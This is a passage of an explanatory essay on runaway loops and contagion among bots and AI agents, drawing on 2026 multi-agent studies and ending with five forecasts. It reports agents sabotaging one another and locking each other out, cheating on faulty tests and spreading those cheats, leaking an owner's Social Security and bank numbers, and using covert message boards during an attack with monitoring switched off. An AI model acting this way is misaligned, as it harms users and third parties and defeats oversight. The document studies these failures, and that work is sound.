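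conda-forge does not rely only on names when it publishes packages. It keeps a list of which feedstock may produce which package and checks new builds against it before copying them to the public channel. This should stop a compromised feedstock from publishing infected versions of other feedstocks' packages, as the npm worm did with a single stolen token. It would not stop a malicious release of the original software, however. Where maintainers have turned on auto-merge, an update from the bot needs only the right account, a marker in the title and passing tests.

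The system's failures are often easy to miss. If a developer tags a release 40.3 instead of 4.0.3, the bot treats later versions as older ones and stops offering updates until a maintainer tells it to ignore the mistake. It also stops offering updates when three pull requests are neglected. These failures are less disruptive than a flood, but people can keep using an outdated package without realising it.

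The arrangement also takes money and continuing work. *Two years of contributions to conda-forge* (Rodríguez-Guerra, 2025) describes how the project's developers used a two-year grant partly to list and document systems that had built up over a decade, and to improve how they store access tokens. GitHub asked the project to shut down one repository, which held more than a million metadata files.

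Nearly all of this evidence comes from conda-forge itself, and it doesn't include a count of how often the bots fail. The project's core developers also control the bots, the shared templates and the publishing system, so they can change all of them together. That advantage would be hard to copy, because a project that installs five bots from five companies can usually change only their settings.

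## What the record predicts for interacting AI agents

Most of the loops on GitHub and Wikipedia involved bots that followed fixed rules. An agent built on a language model reads the situation and decides what to do next, so it could avoid the older bots' mistakes or make new ones. In 2026 several research groups tested this by leaving AI agents to work or talk together and recording what happened.

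### Will the lessons carry over?

There are three main arguments about this, and each has something to be said for it.

According to the wiring argument, loops depend on which events start which programs, and hardly at all on how intelligent the programs are. Claude Code's replies to itself are an example, since its model is very capable but did not control when the monitor started it. If this is right, AI agents need the same limits as older bots.

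The judgment argument is that language models can exercise judgment, unlike fixed rules. The two rules in the Gemini CLI loop kept reversing the same label because neither took the thread into account. A person would have seen the problem after three rounds. A language model, too, can read the thread, recognise the repetition, work out that another agent has conflicting instructions and ask a person to decide.

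According to the contagion argument, AI agents are vulnerable because language models pick up examples and excuses from whatever they read, whereas a bot like Dependabot doesn't start cheating because another bot cheated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also warns that agents may all make the same mistake at once, since many run on the same few models. Agents can do almost anything a computer user can, so nobody can list their possible conflicts in advance the way one could for two rules about a label.

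These arguments are partly about different numbers. Suppose each agent's action reaches n other agents, and each of them responds in kind with probability p. The loop gain is then

g = n × p.

If an action reaches six agents (n = 6) and each responds 10% of the time (p = 0.1), the gain, np, is 0.6 and the chain dies out. At 20% the gain is 1.2 and the chain tends to grow. How the agents are connected determines n, while p depends largely on the model and its instructions. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition to ideas, which tend to spread if each agent meets more than 1/p others. On the judgment argument, p is low in capable models, while on the contagion argument it can be very high.

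### Loops without a limit

The best evidence for the wiring argument comes from agents' source code. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for loops in which an agent can keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them. Seventeen were uncapped retries, and 14 were multi-agent conversations with no limit on turns.

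One loop was in a virtual assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. If the model returned nothing usable, the code added a message asking for a real answer and called the model again. It repeated this until the model gave a usable answer, making the conversation longer each time.

All 68 loops lacked a strong limit because Hou and colleagues counted only loops without one. In 26 of them, the model's own output determined when the loop stopped. The developers of those 26 had relied, perhaps without meaning to, on the judgment argument. Hou and colleagues advise against this and recommend fixed limits on turns, retries and time.

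These loops could run forever, but the study doesn't show how many did. Only 0.7% of the projects were affected. The program missed some loops (a check of other tools' warnings found seven more), but most developers seem to set limits, or at least keep their framework's default limits.

### Do agents notice that they are in a loop?

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, memory and computers, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. One researcher tried four times to trap the agents in a loop.

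1. The researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and also watch that file for changes. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing this for ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the two programs running.
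3. Ash started a conversation with another agent, Flux, which began to mistake its own messages for those of a twin. Ash correctly explained what was happening but did nothing about it. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They were still doing so at least nine days later.

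The agents therefore stopped on their own in two of the four trials. The nine-day conversation is weaker evidence against their judgment than it seems, because both agents were doing what they had been told to do. The conversation also used only about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or fewer than 7,000 a day.

It would have been hard to spot, however. The Gemini CLI bot was obviously repeating itself, but Ash and Flux moved on to designing a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. Someone glancing at the thread would have seen two agents working on a project, and a program that looks for repeated text would probably not have flagged the thread either.

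Noticing a problem also did not ensure that an agent fixed it. Ash described two problems accurately but fixed neither. In another part of the study, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. Shapira and colleagues point out that even an agent with perfect judgment would have failed here, because Ash had no way to mute incoming messages. This strongly supports the wiring argument.

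People can also misjudge loops. The researchers designed these trials after an earlier incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other. The owner panicked and shut Flux down before it emerged that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a closer match to the Gemini CLI loop. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none had information about the others. As with the two label rules, each instruction was reasonable alone, but they could not all be carried out.

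Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models, for up to four hours per run. With every model tested, the agents soon treated the others' obstruction as deliberate and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and killed the others' work. Some disguised their own programs as another agent's.

Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces across models, the agents cleaned up their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by racing the three versions against each other, and the agents whose versions lost gave up their assignments.

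This is the best evidence for the judgment argument, since no fixed rule would have proposed a truce. But the agents did far more damage before they settled than the label rules did in thousands of rounds, and in some of the Mythos runs an agent locked out the others first and made peace later. A simple rule that stopped any agent after it had undone another's work twice would have prevented most of this. The three agents in each run were also copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another, so agents from different companies might take longer to agree.

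### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest test of the contagion argument. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments and recorded the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents on six leading models, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

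Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could therefore pass every test only by cheating. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled with whether the automated check had accepted it.

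| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Six neighbours in a network, none of them cheating | 2% |
| Six neighbours in a network, at least one of them cheating | 44% |

The 94% comes from teams in which the cheats arose naturally, so those agents may have had problems that made cheating easier. Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. The effect was absent in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view.

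The check's approval strongly affected whether agents cheated. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this.

Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. This is relevant to GitHub, where closed pull requests stay on the site and other agents can read them.

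In the network experiments, Vaid linked 256 agents so that each saw the previous work of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest, which left 191 free to choose. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

Copying between neighbours can't explain how the cheating began, even though the comparison of 44% with 2% makes it look like simple copying. At most six of the 191 free agents, about 3%, were neighbours of the planted cheater, so at least two-thirds of the early cheats came from agents that had not yet seen another agent cheat. In Vaid's follow-up, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. This suggests that some agents cheated because they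 could see that honest work was failing.

The networks also worked on only two problems. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second, so how far a cheat spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is mildly reassuring for code platforms, where agents often start each task in a new conversation, but they also read the existing code, which may contain the cheat.

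### When cheating grows and when it fades

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) of Meta, gives a formula for this. Suppose an agent sees k earlier solutions that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it cheats successfully when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the chance that its own code passes when none of them is. While cheats are rare, the share of cheats among passing solutions multiplies in each round by

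R = kθ/u.

With five examples, a 10% chance of copying and an 80% chance of passing honestly, R is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. On a harder task, where agents pass honestly only 25% of the time, R is 2 and cheating spreads. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so cheating should spread most on tasks that agents find difficult. In the experiments on hard tasks, one kind of cheat did become more common as it passed along a chain of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents also began adding code comments justifying the cheat.

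The two studies differ on which models copy cheats. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied one cheat in 52% to 85% of attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. Both results could be correct, because the versions and the cheats were different, but it would be unwise to call any company's models immune. Even GPT-5.5 copied in up to 30% of cases after its first attempt had failed and it had received the error message.

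Review helped in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, but the AI reviewers also rejected some honest solutions. Most of the reviewers accepted more cheating solutions when told that the tests had passed. Review bots on GitHub can usually see the test results, so they may have the same weakness.

### Warnings and what they can do

Written warnings worked surprisingly well on AI agents in several experiments, though they would have no effect on fixed-rule bots. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated.

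Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a different kind of contagion. They gave one agent in a team of six coding agents a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI over humans, and watched whether the others took it up. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 left their coding task to plan a whale translation project. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did not take up AI supremacy, but agents running on some other models did. A short warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune. Ideas also often became weaker or stranger as they passed from agent to agent. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

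*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, describes a more serious incident outside the laboratory. During security testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents found an unintended way to leave each other messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one agent gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour more than caused it. OpenAI had also turned off monitoring for these tests and was using models with weaker safeguards.

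### Many copies of one model

Agents can also fail together without influencing each other. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running on the same model came online at once to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch with the same name. In another, agents sharing a job queue each decided to ask for a place about 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

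This is a purer case of the pull request storm. The agents were not responding to one another, so the loop gain in the usual sense was low, but they all used the same strategy to get ahead.

Mistakes can be more dangerous when agents share them, even if they are no more frequent. Suppose 100 projects each use an agent with a 1% chance of making a certain bad change. If the agents' mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more projects get the bad change is less than one in a million. If the agents all decide alike, there is a 1% chance that all 100 get it. The average is one project in both cases. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because they have different instructions and work on different code. Anthropic expects agents in normal use to vary more than in its experiments, though still less than people would. Similarity also makes code review less effective when the reviewing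 agent tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code.

Newer models seem better at avoiding congestion. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game in a shared repository. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and most of these stayed open. The newer models closed most of theirs. Two of them, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, did so largely by having each agent keep to its own files, much as the Rubin Observatory gives each of its bots different updates. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of work on shared files, but like every other model, it produced only bad games.

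The experiments support the wiring argument about loops, because even an agent that recognises a loop may have no way to leave it. Judgment helps most when agents have conflicting instructions, and it is improving quickly. The contagion argument holds for some models and tasks. It describes a problem that the older bots never had, and that problem will probably matter more as agents read more of each other's work.

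### Where the analogy fails

Automation mistakes are relatively easy to spot and fix on GitHub. Anyone can read the log of a public repository, a maintainer can undo a bad commit, and a bot's owner can switch it off. The version number that kept rising did little harm. But nobody can take back a leaked password, and a maintainer can only block a stranger's agent, not turn it off.

Financial markets move much faster than GitHub. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies found that high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. A loop that takes a day on GitHub could finish in a market before anyone checks the log. But markets are better protected in one respect, because an exchange can halt trading for everyone, as happened that day, while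 a GitHub maintainer can only stop automation in their own repository. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar enforced pauses for other systems of interacting agents.

Email lacks a shared record, because each owner normally sees only their own agent's messages. The effects of an email are also hard to undo. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher with no authority over an agent called Jarvis asked it to summarise recent emails, and Jarvis disclosed its owner's Social Security number and bank account number. Switching Jarvis off would not have made the information private again. In another trial, Shapira and colleagues found that ten emails with large attachments were enough to disable an agent's mail server.

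Mistakes in physical systems can be irreversible. Two people died in 2003 when American missile defences, working automatically, brought down the British aircraft they were in. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. The ability to override a system is of little use if its operators have no reason to doubt it until it is too late.

A readable record helps only if somebody reads it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deleted the agents' first message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set up another. Wikipedia's editors noticed every bot fight that Geiger and Halfaker found. Companies that run agents on private systems will have the logs, but they may not have thousands of volunteers to read them, as Wikipedia does.

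The lessons from code platforms should therefore apply best in settings where mistakes develop slowly and are easy to see and reverse. In other settings, the same causes are likely to be present, but a project can't rely on trial and error to find the right limit.

### Five predictions

These predictions run to the end of 2028. The percentages are rough judgments, not the output of a model.

1. Agents will continue to get stuck in endless exchanges wherever nothing outside the model limits them, even as models improve (90%). Claude Code's replies to itself are the closest case. A large trial could refute this by letting several hundred groups of current agents talk without limits, under ordinary instructions, and finding that 99% of them stopped soon after finishing their work.

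2. Maintainers of public projects will lose more time to the sheer number of agents' pull requests than to agents caught in loops (85%). DataFusion's backlog grew without any sign of a loop. This prediction would be wrong if a broad survey found that maintainers spent more time stopping and cleaning up after loops than reviewing and closing unwanted submissions.

3. At least once, agents built on the same model will make the same harmful change in 100 or more unrelated public repositories within a day, with no attacker behind it (60%). The duplicate fixes sent to OpenClaw and the identical branch names in Anthropic's experiment both point this way. If no such incident has come to light by the end of 2028, the prediction has failed. Public logs should make one fairly easy to find.

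4. Once a project has merged a cheat, agents that work on its code later will cheat more often (65%). The support comes from Vaid, since code platforms have not yet produced a well-documented case. Researchers could test it by giving agents the same tasks in two copies of real repositories, one of which contains a merged cheat. If several leading models cheated equally often in both, the prediction would be wrong.

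5. The most expensive accident caused by agents reacting to one another will happen somewhere other than a public code platform (80%). The contrast between the Gemini CLI loop and the 2010 crash supports this. An accidental loop or pile-up on a site like GitHub that cost more than any such accident in markets, email or physical systems would refute this.
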